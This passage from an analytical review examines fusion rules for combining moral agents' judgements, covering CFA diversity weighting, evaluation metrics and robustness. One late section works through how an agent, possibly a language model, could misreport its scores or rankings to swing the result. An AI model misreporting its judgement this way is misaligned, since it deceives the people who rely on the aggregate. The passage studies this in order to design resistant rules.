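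Cognitive diversity therefore measures a difference in scoring style, which may have little to do with a difference in moral views. In the running example, if Authority reversed its scores, giving R 6.0 and Q 5.0, it would side with Loyalty against Fairness, but all three diversity strengths would stay the same. The weighting treated Fairness and Authority as duplicates only because their scores fell at the same rate, and it would do this even if the two agents held opposite views.

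Wu and colleagues distinguish cognitive diversity from the usual correlations between scores or ranks, but they also say it helps reduce conflict and redundancy between moral agents. It can't do this reliably if it doesn't detect conflict over how they rank the options. Computing a rank correlation as well would help show whether two agents disagree.

### Opposite weights for scores and ranks

CFA uses diversity strength in two different formulas. If agent j gives option x the score sⱼ(x) and the rank rⱼ(x), then

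weighted score of x = [ DS₁ × s₁(x) + … + DSₜ × sₜ(x) ] / [ DS₁ + … + DSₜ ]

weighted rank of x = [ r₁(x) / DS₁ + … + rₜ(x) / DSₜ ] / [ 1/DS₁ + … + 1/DSₜ ]

Each agent's weight is proportional to its diversity strength in the first formula and to the inverse of that strength in the second, so the agents with the most weight under one formula have the least under the other.

| Agent | Diversity strength | Weight in score fusion | Weight in rank fusion |
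|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 43% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 29% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 29% | 37.5% |

CFA gives the agent with the most unusual scoring style the most weight when it combines scores and the least when it combines ranks. If the two weighted rules pick different options, the difference may come from the weights rather than from the choice between scores and ranks.

In the running example, score fusion gives Loyalty 50% of the weight, and P wins with 0.85, against 0.5 each for R and Q. Rank fusion gives Loyalty only 20% and the other two agents 40% each, so Q wins with an average rank of 1.4, against 2 for P and 2.6 for R. Q wins only because rank fusion inverts the weights. If it used the same weights as score fusion, all three options would tie at an average rank of 2.

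Neither Wu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues give a reason for the inverse where they introduce the formula. A high score is good while a high rank number is bad, and perhaps the inverse is meant to account for this. But the difference in direction does not call for different weights, because Borda points, for which higher is better, give the same order as average ranks if the weights are the same.

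The problem is clearer with the weights that Xu and colleagues base on accuracy, which they also invert for rank fusion. Suppose two systems have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. The better one gets 60% of the weight in score fusion but only 40% in rank fusion, so the less accurate system has more influence on the combined ranking, which seems undesirable.

Other CFA papers describe the weights differently. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification with Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion* (2025) and *InFusionLayer* (2026), which presents a software tool for CFA, both describe diversity strength as the weight for both scores and ranks. According to *A Model Fusion Approach for Enhancing Credit Approval Decision Making* (2026), the weighting is meant to favour systems with higher performance and higher diversity. Inverse weights instead favour systems with lower diversity. An unusual scoring style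 might be a sign of unreliability, but that would justify inverting the weights for scores as much as for ranks. Until someone justifies the difference, it seems safer to use the same weights for both.

### Does high diversity favour ranks?

CFA researchers also use cognitive diversity to choose between scores and ranks. Hsu and colleagues reported in 2002 that, in mathematical analysis and simulations of search systems, combining ranks worked better than combining scores under certain conditions. In *Combining Multiple Scoring Systems for Target Tracking Using Rank-Score Characteristics*, Lyons and Hsu summarise the condition as a rule of thumb: combine scores if the systems' rank-score functions are very similar, and ranks if they are very different.

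They say only that the difference between the functions must be "sufficiently large", and give no general threshold. They tested the idea on twelve video sequences in which software had to follow several moving targets that sometimes hid one another, and concluded that diversity was an effective guide to choosing a rule. However, their score rule gave less weight to features whose scores varied more, so it was not a plain average.

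The pattern had already appeared in an experiment with search engines. In *Analyses of Multiple Evidence Combination*, Lee (1997) merged, in pairs, the results of six systems that had searched the same collection for 50 queries. The merging rule added each document's normalised scores, then multiplied the sum by the number of systems that had found the document. Lee also applied the rule to evenly spaced scores calculated from the ranks. The normalised scores did better for 14 of the 15 pairs, though never by more than 0.009 on an accuracy measure that ranged from about 0.32 to 0.37.

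Lee then paired up four systems, two of which had rank-score functions very different from those of the other two. Combining ranks worked better for all four pairs of dissimilar systems, by about 1% to 3%, and combining scores worked better for both pairs of similar systems, as the rule of thumb predicts. But the six pairs came from only four systems and the same 50 queries, the differences were small, and Lee illustrated the shapes of the functions with a single query.

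Lee explains that even normalised scores can give one system more influence than another. If one system's normalised scores are higher than another's at every rank, the documents it finds get higher totals, whether or not it is the better system. Using ranks removes this accidental weighting. The weighting is not always harmful, though, because a system that is worse on average may still be better on many queries. The weakest of Lee's first six systems beat the strongest on 18 of the 50 queries.

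### Recent tests in which scores did as well or better

Xu and colleagues cite as a theorem that combining ranks has an advantage when diversity is high, but their own best results came from combining scores. They trained 29 models, including 20 simulated quantum circuits, on four tasks, including detecting heart disease and spam. For each task, they discarded any model that did no better than guessing, identified the pairs with the highest cognitive diversity, and chose five models, using accuracy to decide which to keep or add. The best of the 156 combinations of these models was a score combination on all four tasks.

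In *Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Tsaryk and colleagues (2026) used eye movements to predict which of two faces a person would find more attractive. They counted how many of each system's 70 most confident predictions were right. The best single classifier got 63 right, and the best average-score and average-rank combinations both got 65. The best weighted-score and weighted-rank combinations both got 64, but nine weighted-score combinations reached that number and only two weighted-rank combinations did. The two methods weight the systems in opposite ways, so this difference may be due to the weights.

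One of the five classifiers, a decision tree, gave many items the same score. The researchers feared that these ties would make rank fusion unstable, so they used only scores in the first round of fusion, which removed the ties, and then introduced ranks. Cognitive diversity does not reveal this practical limit on rank fusion, which may well apply to language models that use only a few different scores.

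Both studies chose the best of many combinations and evaluated it on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new data. Both also used few items. The largest improvement that Xu and colleagues report, from 78.45% to 84.48% accuracy at predicting diabetes, is 7 more correct answers out of 116. The results do show that choosing diverse systems does not guarantee that ranks will work better than scores. They do not refute the rule of thumb, because neither study tested whether ranks improve relative to scores as diversity rises.

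### How accuracy and diversity interact

Sniatynski, Shepherd and colleagues (2024), in *The DIRAC framework*, studied when averaging two rankings gives a ranking more accurate than either one alone. They measured each ranking's accuracy by its rank correlation with a known target ranking, and the diversity of two rankings by their rank correlation with each other. Two rankings are therefore diverse if they put the options in different orders, whereas cognitive diversity ignores the order.

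The researchers first simulated many pairs of rankings. Whether fusion helped depended on the accuracy of both rankings and the correlation between them, with a clear boundary between the pairs that improved and those that did not. The researchers then tested this boundary on 18,135 fusions of medical data. Each fusion averaged two body measurements from X-ray scans, and they checked whether the average predicted an MRI measurement better than either measurement did alone. The boundary also described the outcomes of these fusions.

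A short formula shows why accuracy and diversity have to be considered together. Suppose two rankings without ties have correlations a and b with the target, and a correlation of c with each other. The correlation of their average ranks with the target is then

(a + b) / √(2 + 2c)

| Accuracy of ranking 1 (a) | Accuracy of ranking 2 (b) | Correlation between them (c) | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
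| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | -0.2 | 0.63 |

Fusing two equally accurate rankings helps more when they are less alike. Fusing a ranking with a much less accurate one usually makes the result worse, unless the two differ so much that their errors largely cancel.

Two accurate rankings can differ only so much. If two rankings are exact opposites, like those of Loyalty and Fairness, and one has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the other has a correlation of −0.5. Averaging the two rankings makes every option tie.

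Sniatynski and colleagues do not directly test ranks against scores, but in their earlier work on sorting cases into two classes, accuracy and diversity predicted the result of fusion even better after they converted scores to ranks. They describe score fusion as looking like rank fusion with added noise. The result of rank fusion is therefore easier to predict, but not necessarily more accurate.

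### From known targets to moral questions

All these studies had a correct answer to check results against, such as a relevant document, a diagnosis or a person's actual choice. The findings apply best to moral questions that also have a correct answer, because a designer can then measure each agent's accuracy on past cases and test whether ranks or scores work better. If the agents represent different values, the accuracy that the DIRAC framework requires is undefined.

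The reason fusion works in search may not apply to moral judgements. Lee found that two search systems typically shared 75% to 83% of the relevant documents they retrieved but only 29% to 44% of the irrelevant ones, so agreement between systems was good evidence that a document was relevant. Moral agents would also need to tend to make different mistakes for their agreement to be good evidence.

Lee's systems also scored many more options. They returned up to 1,000 documents for each query, so their rank-score functions had a recognisable shape. With three moral options, the whole function depends on the middle score, and a small change in that score can alter the cognitive diversity a good deal. It would be better to estimate an agent's scoring style from many cases than from just the case being decided.

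Diversity weights are also hard to justify as a way of sharing influence between values. Credence, reliability and the share of a population that holds a view are plausible reasons to give an agent more weight, but an unusually large gap between its second- and third-place scores is not, at least without evidence that agents with such gaps judge better. The weights do not protect minorities either, because an agent whose views nobody shares can have an ordinary rank-score function.

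### Expansion and reduction

A single round of CFA leaves 104 fused orderings to choose from, and choosing the most accurate one requires known answers. A multilayer version, which researchers presented in *Multi-layer Combinatorial Fusion using Cognitive Diversity* (2020), uses diversity to narrow them down instead. Wu and colleagues apply it to five moral agents as follows:

1. Expand: combine each of the 26 subsets in four ways, which turns 5 scoring systems into 104.
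2. Compute the diversity strength of each of the 104 systems.
3. Reduce: keep the 5 systems with the highest diversity strength.
4. Repeat the cycle with these 5 until the highest diversity strength falls below 0.05 or the process reaches six layers.
5. Combine the last 5 systems by average rank.

The options here are pairs of moral claims, whereas the earlier paper used single claims. Of 11,375 test questions, 1,552 stopped at the first layer, 5,457 at the second and 2,988 at the third. Only 74 reached the sixth. The systems usually become more alike from layer to layer, as expected when each layer averages mixtures of the same five agents.

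Some of the 104 systems may be duplicates. Wu and colleagues' pseudocode computes diversity strength separately within each subset. In a pair, each agent's diversity strength is its distance from the other, so both agents get the same weight and the weighted combinations are the same as the unweighted ones. The ten pairs would then produce 20 different systems instead of 40, leaving at most 84 in total.

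A more serious concern for moral fusion is that the reduction step can remove an agent entirely. Any given agent, such as Care, is missing from 11 of the 26 subsets, and therefore from 44 of the 104 systems. The procedure does not guarantee that any of the 5 systems it keeps will include Care, and if none does, Care has no influence on any later layer. A designer who wants every value to count could require each agent to appear in at least one remaining system.

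Like cognitive diversity, the stopping rule can miss disagreement about how the options rank. In the running example, the highest diversity strength is 0.058, barely above the threshold. If Loyalty had scored P at 8.2 instead of 8, the highest strength would be 0.046 and the process would stop for lack of diversity, even though Loyalty ranks the options in the opposite order from the other two agents. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would raise the 0.046 to 0.057, enough for the process to continue.

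Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the algorithm is mainly empirical. They have no formal account of how diversity changes from layer to layer or when the process is certain to converge.

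## Experiments that fused moral agents by score and by rank

In March and August 2026, Wu and colleagues published two systems that apply CFA to the answers of moral agents. Only the March experiment compares average scores with average ranks over a full set of test questions. Ranks did slightly better, but weaknesses in the comparison make this result hard to interpret.

### The questions and the March system

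Both systems rely on the same collection of moral questions. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) took opinion questions from Reddit, had three chatbots reply to them, and selected about 38,000 exchanges with moral content. Three annotators worked separately on each exchange. Each wrote a rule of thumb that applied to the reply, such as "Breaking the law is wrong", marked which moral foundations the rule concerned, and wrote a revised answer to the question that agreed with the rule or was at least neutral. The corpus therefore has about 114,000 rows, three for each exchange, and one question can have three different revised answers.

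The March system handles a test question as follows:

1. The five tuned models, one per moral foundation, answer the question.
2. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, splits the answers into single moral claims.
3. The classifier scores every claim on the five foundations, which gives five scoring systems.
4. CFA ranks the claims with all 26 subsets of these systems, in each of its four ways.
5. For each of the four ways, the researchers compare the 26 resulting candidates with the annotator's revised answer and keep the closest one.
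6. A language model rewrites that claim as an answer to the question.

Step 5 requires the reference answer, so the system could not work this way on a new question.

### Merging the answers as text

The main outside comparison is with a method that uses neither score fusion nor rank fusion. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) also started from five moral agents based on a 12-billion-parameter model. They trained each agent by reinforcement learning, using a classifier for that agent's value to provide the reward. Measured by these classifiers, the Care agent's answers conformed to care 96.7% of the time, up from 74.7% before training. This is weak evidence of better moral judgement, because the same classifiers provided the reward and the test.

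Another copy of the model then acts as the aggregator. It receives the question, the five answers and the user's moral profile, and writes a single answer. The profile is a list of numbers for how far the user adheres to each value. It serves the same purpose as the weights in a fusion rule, but the aggregator learned how to use it from examples, when Dognin and colleagues trained it to reproduce the revised answers in the corpus.

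This trained aggregator generally came closest to the revised answers. A Llama 2 chatbot that merged the agents' answers without such training did worst, but it improved when its prompt contained example answers from the corpus instead. Knowing how the annotators write may therefore matter as much for this test as having five moral perspectives. Wu and colleagues take their comparison figures from the published version, *Contextual value alignment* (2025).

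### Two measures of similarity

Wu and colleagues evaluated answers by their similarity to the revised answer. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that sequence has L words, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

This is the usual F1 score, which balances the share of the answer that matches against the share of the reference that matches.

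An example from the August paper shows how much answer length affects ROUGE-L. The question is what the world would be like if global recycling had not begun in the 1990s, and the reference answer is "There could be a lot of pollution. Recycling helps conserve the environment." The Care agent's answer has 38 words, of which only "there", "be" and "pollution" match in order, so its ROUGE-L is 6 / (38 + 12) = 0.12. One of the claims extracted from that answer is "Recycling reduces pollution and helps protect the environments". It also has three matching words but is only 8 words long, so it scores 6 / (8 + 12) = 0.30. Splitting the answer therefore more than doubles the score before any fusion.

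ROUGE-L can also give a high score to an answer that contradicts the reference. "There could not be a lot of pollution. Recycling never helps conserve the environment" contains all 12 reference words in order and scores 0.92.

The other measure, BERTScore, gives credit for different words with similar meanings. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out that some older measures consider "people like visiting places abroad" closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is. BERTScore avoids this by using a language model to turn each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on its context. It then proceeds in three steps:

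1. For each word in the reference, find the most similar word in the answer. The average of these similarities is the recall.
2. For each word in the answer, find the most similar word in the reference. The average is the precision.
3. Combine the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

BERTScore can in theory range from -1 to 1, but in practice even unrelated texts score high. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and dividing by 1 − b. The software's documentation on PyPI, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, gives an example in which this changes a score of 0.959 to 0.759, which implies that b is about 0.83 for the default English model. On the corpus itself, Ziems and colleagues found that a randomly drawn rule of thumb had a BERTScore of 0.896 against the closest of the three correct rules, while their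 best model reached 0.935.

BERTScore can also give high scores to texts with opposite meanings. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives an example of a translation that scores 0.85 even though it confuses "happiness" and "anger", its only difference from the reference. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier studies in which BERTScore and related measures stayed high when one sentence negated the other. This is a serious fault for moral claims, where the only difference that matters may be between "you should" and "you should not".

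### Did ranks do better?

| Method (March 2026) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent (Loyalty) | 0.1376 | 0.8663 |
| Merging the five full answers | 0.1318 | 0.8654 |
| Contextual aggregation, better of two versions | 0.1450 | 0.8754 |
| CFA, average score | 0.1594 | 0.8831 |
| CFA, weighted score | 0.1598 | 0.8832 |
| CFA, average rank | 0.1691 | 0.8847 |
| CFA, weighted rank | 0.1692 | 0.8849 |

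Average rank beat average score by 0.0097 on ROUGE-L and 0.0016 on BERTScore. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' cognitive diversity. Weighting by diversity strength changed the results by at most 0.0004, so the difference cannot be explained by CFA inverting those weights for ranks.

Both differences are small. If the answer and the reference have 12 words each, one more matching word raises ROUGE-L by 2/24, or 0.083, so a gain of 0.0097 equals about one extra matching word in every eight or nine answers. If the researchers used the default English model for BERTScore, the rescaled results are about 0.31 for average score and 0.32 for average rank, against 0.21 for the best single agent. On this measure, the gain from using ranks instead of scores was therefore about a tenth of the gain from using CFA instead of the best agent.

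Wu and colleagues report no error bars. The test set has about 11,400 rows, so even a difference of 0.0016 could be too large to be due to chance, although rows that share a question are not independent. A bigger problem is that they used the reference answer to pick the best of 26 candidates.

This selection favours whichever rule produces more varied candidates. If the claims' similarity to the reference follows a bell curve, the best of four different claims is on average 0.18 standard deviations closer to the reference than the best of three. With a standard deviation of 0.009, one more distinct candidate per question would produce the entire BERTScore difference, even if neither rule was better at putting good claims first. A spread of that size seems plausible, because in two questions that the August paper describes in detail, the best combination in the first layer scored 0.004 and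 0.009 higher than the best single scoring system.

Ranks might also produce more variety. Each foundation appears in 15 of the 26 subsets, so a claim with a huge lead on loyalty could easily win on average score in most of the subsets that include loyalty. Average rank counts that lead as a single place, which gives other claims more chances to win. Wu and colleagues do not report how many different claims each rule selected, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. They show all 26 candidates for one question, and ranks consistently did better on it, but one question is not much evidence.

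The selection also makes the comparison with the other methods unfair, because each single agent had one attempt at a question, while CFA had up to 26 and kept the best. A fairer baseline would also use the reference to pick the best of the five agents' answers to each question.

### What the five scores measure

The classifier, rather than any of the five agents, judges the claims. It detects which foundations a claim concerns, which is different from approving of the claim.

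Ziems and colleagues give an example of the difference. Asked about smoking marijuana illegally, a chatbot replied that it smokes to relax and that this helps its anxiety. One rule of thumb for the exchange was "It is bad to use harmful substances", and another was that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works. Both rules concern possible harm, but the reply violates the first and agrees with the second. Classifying both rules as being about care therefore doesn't determine which one a caring person would choose.

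Fusing such scores favours claims that touch on several values, which are not necessarily claims that several moral outlooks would accept. "Children should obey their parents" and "Children should never obey their parents" might both get a high authority score, while an agent that valued authority would presumably score them far apart. The classifier also represents each claim with a sentence-embedding model, a type that has shown the same weakness with negation as BERTScore.

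The labels are also noisy. When people labelled the moral foundations of rules that others had written, their agreement had an F1 score of 57 out of 100 for care and only 31 for sanctity. Some of the small differences in the classifier's output between claims may therefore reflect uncertainty about what the labels mean.

Even a perfect similarity score would mean only that an answer resembled what one annotator wrote. The 186 annotators all lived in the United States, and a quarter of them leaned conservative. Two annotators could write opposite answers to the same question, and a system could not then match both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the August paper that BERTScore does not capture all aspects of value alignment, and they call human evaluation essential.

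### How much comes from shorter answers?

The August system applies the multilayer version of CFA to pairs of claims. In the recycling example, the five answers produced 14 claims, which make 91 pairs. The system chose a pair with one claim about higher pollution and one about conserving the environment, and GPT-4.1 nano combined the two claims into a single sentence.

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens without some parts of the system, which makes this experiment more informative than the one in March.

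| Basis of the answer (August 2026) | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Five full answers, merged | 0.8621 |
| Best single agent | 0.8663 |
| Two rounds of debate between the agents | 0.8698 |
| One pair of claims, picked at random | 0.8827 |
| One pair, chosen with a single layer of fusion | 0.9007 |
| One pair, chosen with several layers | 0.9098 |

The full system scores 0.0435 higher than the best single agent. Picking a pair of claims at random, without any fusion rule, achieves 0.0164 of that gain (38%). Choosing the pair with a single layer of fusion adds 0.0180 (41%), and the further layers add 0.0091 (21%).

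Length probably accounts for much of that part. The revised answers are short and usually contain one or two moral ideas, while the agents' answers are longer. Using two pairs instead of one lowered the score from 0.9098 to 0.8936 when the system chose the pairs, and from 0.8827 to 0.8701 when it picked them at random. In both cases, the additional claims lowered the score by more than the extra layers had raised it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the short reference answers explain the drop.

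Splitting shortens the text, but GPT-4.1 nano also rewrites the agents' sentences as clear, independent claims, so some of the gain may come from its wording. The final rewriting step seems to matter little, since evaluating the chosen pair directly gave 0.9075.

In August, a random pair scored 0.8827, almost the same as the 0.8831 that average score reached in March using the reference answer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the March system selected single claims and the August system selected pairs. A randomly chosen single claim would have been a useful baseline in March.

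Choosing a pair by fusion still did clearly better than choosing one at random, even though the scores came from a classifier that detects topics. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Wu and colleagues do not explain how they chose among the 104 combinations for the single-layer result. If they again used the reference answer to choose, 0.0180 is too high an estimate of what fusion adds.

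The August experiment does not compare score fusion with rank fusion over the full test set, because its last step always uses average ranks. The paper lists the best rules for only two questions. In the first layer, scores did best on one (0.8621) and average ranks did best on the other (0.8756).

The best result also did not improve steadily from layer to layer on these two questions. On the first, it rose to 0.8659 in the second layer, fell to 0.8596 in the third and fourth, and returned to 0.8659 in the fifth. On the other, it fell from 0.8756 to 0.8698 in the second layer and ended at 0.8797 in the sixth.

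### Judging whether an action is clearly wrong

Wu and colleagues also tested multilayer fusion on a task with a correct answer, the Commonsense Morality part of the ETHICS benchmark. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors released ETHICS in 2020. Each Commonsense Morality example describes an action in anything from a sentence to several paragraphs, and the task is to predict whether most annotators considered the action clearly wrong.

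The five agents were a linear classifier, two classifiers built from decision trees (XGBoost and a random forest), and two fine-tuned language models (RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large). Each makes its own judgement about every action, unlike the five moral scoring systems in the other experiments. The process stopped after three layers.

| Layer | Best single system | Best combination | Rule for the best combination |
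|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8970 | 0.9331 | Average score |
| 2 | 0.8988 | 0.9243 | Average score |
| 3 | 0.9166 | 0.9220 | Weighted score |

The best combination used scores in every layer. In the first layer, it averaged the scores of XGBoost, the random forest and DeBERTa, which reduced the error rate from 10.3% for the best single agent to 6.7%, an accuracy of 0.9331. The final accuracy was lower, at 0.9220, though Wu and colleagues emphasise that it exceeds the 0.9040 that Hendrycks and co-authors reported for RoBERTa-large.

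The single systems improved from layer to layer because, after the first layer, each was already a combination. The best combinations became slightly worse, probably in part because the systems had become more alike, so combining them helped less. The reduction step may also have discarded some of the most accurate combinations, since it selects for diversity strength rather than accuracy.

The result fits poorly with the view that ranks work better than scores when cognitive diversity is high. The three conventional classifiers had similar rank-score functions, as did the two language models, but the two groups differed strongly. The winning first-layer combination included members of both groups, so on that view ranks should have had the advantage. But the paper reports only the best combination in each layer, so ranks may have been almost as good. The order could also change on new data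 if the researchers used the test answers to identify the winners.

Rank fusion also has a disadvantage specific to this task. The items are separate actions, not alternatives in one situation, so an action's rank depends on which other actions are in the test. Someone has to choose a position in the fused ranking above which actions count as wrong. Adding many harmless actions to the test could then change the verdict on an action even if no agent has reconsidered it. Scores allow a fixed cut-off, such as a 50% probability that the action is wrong.

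### What a direct test would need

A direct test should start with agents that judge every option themselves. This is feasible, since *Value Entanglement* and *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* both obtained numerical moral ratings directly from language models. All the agents should judge the same fixed list of options, and the fusion rules should choose from that list without access to the correct answer, so that each rule has one attempt per question. If the agents are weighted, each agent should have the same weight in score fusion as in rank fusion.

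The test should include at least the raw mean, a normalised mean and the average rank. Each of these rules picks a different option in the running example. If an experiment compares only the raw mean and the average rank, researchers could credit ranks with an improvement that min-max normalisation would also have achieved.

Only questions on which the rules choose different options can show which rule is better, so researchers should report how many there are. If one rule makes the better choice in 55% of these cases, a test needs about 800 of them to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. If the rules disagree on one question in ten, that requires about 8,000 questions in total. The error bars should also allow for questions that appear more than once, as they do in the Moral Integrity Corpus.

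By the CFA rule of thumb, the advantage of ranks should grow as the agents' rank-score functions differ more. To find out whether it does, and so when ranks help, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with many panels of agents, some with similar functions and some with very different ones. Choosing five agents once and reporting a single average, as in March, cannot test the rule.

The hardest part is deciding what makes one choice better than another. For questions like the one in Commonsense Morality, accuracy on new cases is enough. For contested questions, people with different values could compare the chosen options without knowing which rule had selected them. The results should include each group's responses as well as the average. Otherwise, a rule that pleases a large majority could look best even if it always ignores the same minority.

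Even then, agreement with people's verdicts may not be enough. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests of such agreement may not adequately assess the moral reasoning that models need in practice. The agents that a fusion rule combines may reach the same verdict for good or bad reasons, and their scores and ranks would not show the difference.

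## Unreliable, correlated and strategic agents

An agent may be faulty, deliberately misreport its judgement, or largely repeat another agent's. All three can distort both score fusion and rank fusion, though not to the same degree.

### How far one agent can move the result

Suppose five agents score three options, X, Y and Z, from 0 to 10. The fifth agent usually agrees with the others, but then develops a fault. The arrows show the results before and after the fault.

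| | X | Y | Z | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to 4 | 8, 7, 8, 7 | 6, 6, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | |
| Agent 5, working | 8 | 6 | 2 | |
| Agent 5, faulty | 0 | 10 | 5 | |
| Mean | 7.6 → 6.0 | 5.8 → 6.6 | 2.4 → 3.0 | X → Y |
| Median | 8 → 7 | 6 → 6 | 2 → 3 | X → X |
| Borda total | 10 → 8 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 1 | X → X |

The fault changes the winner only under the mean. If n agents use a scale w points wide, one agent can move an option's mean by up to w/n (2 points here) and the gap between two options' means by up to twice that. On an unbounded scale, one agent can move the mean any distance. A theory with very little credence can dominate expected choiceworthiness in the same way.

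The median is much harder to move than the mean. As long as more than half of the agents work properly, it stays between the lowest and highest scores that the working agents gave.

Ranks don't record how extreme a score is, which is why the figure-skating judge's 7 did less damage to the total of ranks than to the total score. With m options, one agent can change an option's Borda total by at most m − 1 points, so this protection weakens as the number of options grows. Suppose there are six options, and agents 1 to 4 all rank X first and Y second, which gives X 20 points and Y 16. If the faulty agent ranks Y first and X last, Y wins by 21 to 20.

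### Misreporting on purpose

An agent that cares about the result can choose whichever false report helps it most. A rule is called "strategyproof" if no agent can get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). Most common fusion rules are not strategyproof.

Under score fusion, an agent can change the result by exaggerating its scores. In the running example, R, Fairness's last choice, leads P by only 0.2 points on total score. If Fairness lowers its score for R from 5.0 to 4.7, P wins. If it instead reports 10 for its favourite, Q, and 0 for both R and P, Q wins with 16 points, against 15 for R and 13.9 for P.

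Normalisation removes the benefit of using a wide range, but an agent can still misreport an option's score within that range. After min-max normalisation, P leads Q by 2.6 to 2.0. If Fairness reports 5.0 for P instead of 5.9, P's total falls to 1.7 and Q wins.

Under rank fusion, an agent can place a strong rival last. Suppose the list also includes two terrible responses, S and T, which all three agents honestly rank fourth and fifth. The Borda totals are then 10 for Q, 9 for P, 8 for R, 3 for S and 0 for T. If Loyalty moves Q from third place to last, below S and T, Q drops to 8 points and P, which Loyalty prefers to Q, wins. Fairness and Authority could retaliate by placing P last, but then R, which they like less than P, would win with 10 points against Q's 8. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules pick Q in all these cases, because Fairness and Authority form a majority for Q over every other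 option, but agents can manipulate both rules in other profiles.

Taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate when the agents are choosing a single number and each wants the result to be as close as possible to its own view. Suppose one agent thinks an action deserves an 8 and two others think it deserves a 5. The mean is 6, and the first agent can raise it to 6.67 by reporting 10, but the median is 5 either way. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) advises against averaging when the parties have an interest in the outcome and can misrepresent their views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a median to the preferences people report when training a model, and proves that honesty is approximately their best strategy. The possible gain from lying shrinks as the amount of data grows.

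This protection does not extend to picking the option with the highest median. Suppose one agent scores x at 4 and y at 3, while the other two score x at 10 and 2, and y at 8 and 5. The median is 4 for x and 5 for y, so y wins. If the first agent instead reports 10 for x, the median for x rises to 10 and x wins.

### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem is general. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) states their theorem for rules that turn rankings into a single winner without using chance. If there are at least three options, each of them can win, and no agent is a dictator, then for some combination of rankings an agent can gain by misreporting its own.

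Strategic voting can be avoided when one of these conditions does not hold. With two options, an honest vote is always best under majority rule. If the agents' preferences fit a line of options, as in the case that avoids Arrow's theorem, choosing the middle agent's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. Following the ranking of one agent picked at random is also strategyproof.

The theorem does not cover score rules, because their inputs are not rankings, but Gibbard also proved a broader result that does. If a rule does not use chance, is not a dictatorship and can choose among three or more options, some agent's best report will sometimes depend on what the others report.

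The theorem does not show how often manipulation is possible, how hard it is to find, or whether agents will attempt it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test of whether language models can find a false ballot that helps the voter they represent. The test has 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options, and that voter can manipulate half of them. A program tries every possible ballot, at most 120 rankings, to find which ones help. The paper reports results for random ballots but not for language models. In the elections that the voter can manipulate, a random ballot improves the voter's result 12.8% of the time under Borda and 21.7% under Copeland. Manipulation therefore takes some calculation, but with so few options a short program can do it.

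Many moral agents, such as a classifier that scores claims, have no stake in the result and so no reason to exaggerate. Strategic misreporting is a more realistic concern when people with an interest in the decision supply the judgements, when a designer instructs each model to argue for one value, or when training rewards an agent for getting the outcome it favours, as it did for the competing learners in Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting.

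### Estimating reliability from the scores alone

Unreliable agents can be given less weight, but moral questions may have no known answers against which to measure reliability. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* estimates reliability from the agents' own scores. The researchers took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o mini summarised each one neutrally. Four older models (Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku) then gave the narrator's behaviour acceptability scores from 0 to 1 from the perspectives of justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense.

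The method assumes that each behaviour is either acceptable or unacceptable from a given perspective, but that nobody observes which. Each model has two bell curves, one for the scores it gives to acceptable behaviour and one for the scores it gives to unacceptable behaviour. Both are truncated normal distributions, which means that they stop at 0 and 1. An expectation-maximisation procedure estimates the curves and the hidden answers together:

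1. Start by assuming that every model's curves have means of 0.8 for acceptable behaviour and 0.2 for unacceptable behaviour, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. For each dilemma and perspective, multiply together the heights of the models' "acceptable" curves at the scores they gave. Call the result A, and let B be the same product for the "unacceptable" curves. The collective probability that the behaviour is acceptable is A / (A + B).
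3. Recompute the mean and spread of each model's curves. A score counts towards the "acceptable" curve in proportion to the collective probability, and towards the "unacceptable" curve in proportion to the remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

A model has more influence if its two curves are narrow and far apart. The means for acceptable and unacceptable behaviour ended up at 0.66 and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, and at 0.53 and 0.40 for Llama 2. With these curves, a score of 0.7 from GPT-4o mini is about 7.9 times as likely for acceptable as for unacceptable behaviour, and the same score from Llama 2 is about 5.5 times as likely. If both models give 0.7, these ratios multiply to give odds of about 43 to 1, or a collective probability of 0.98, although the average score is 0.7.

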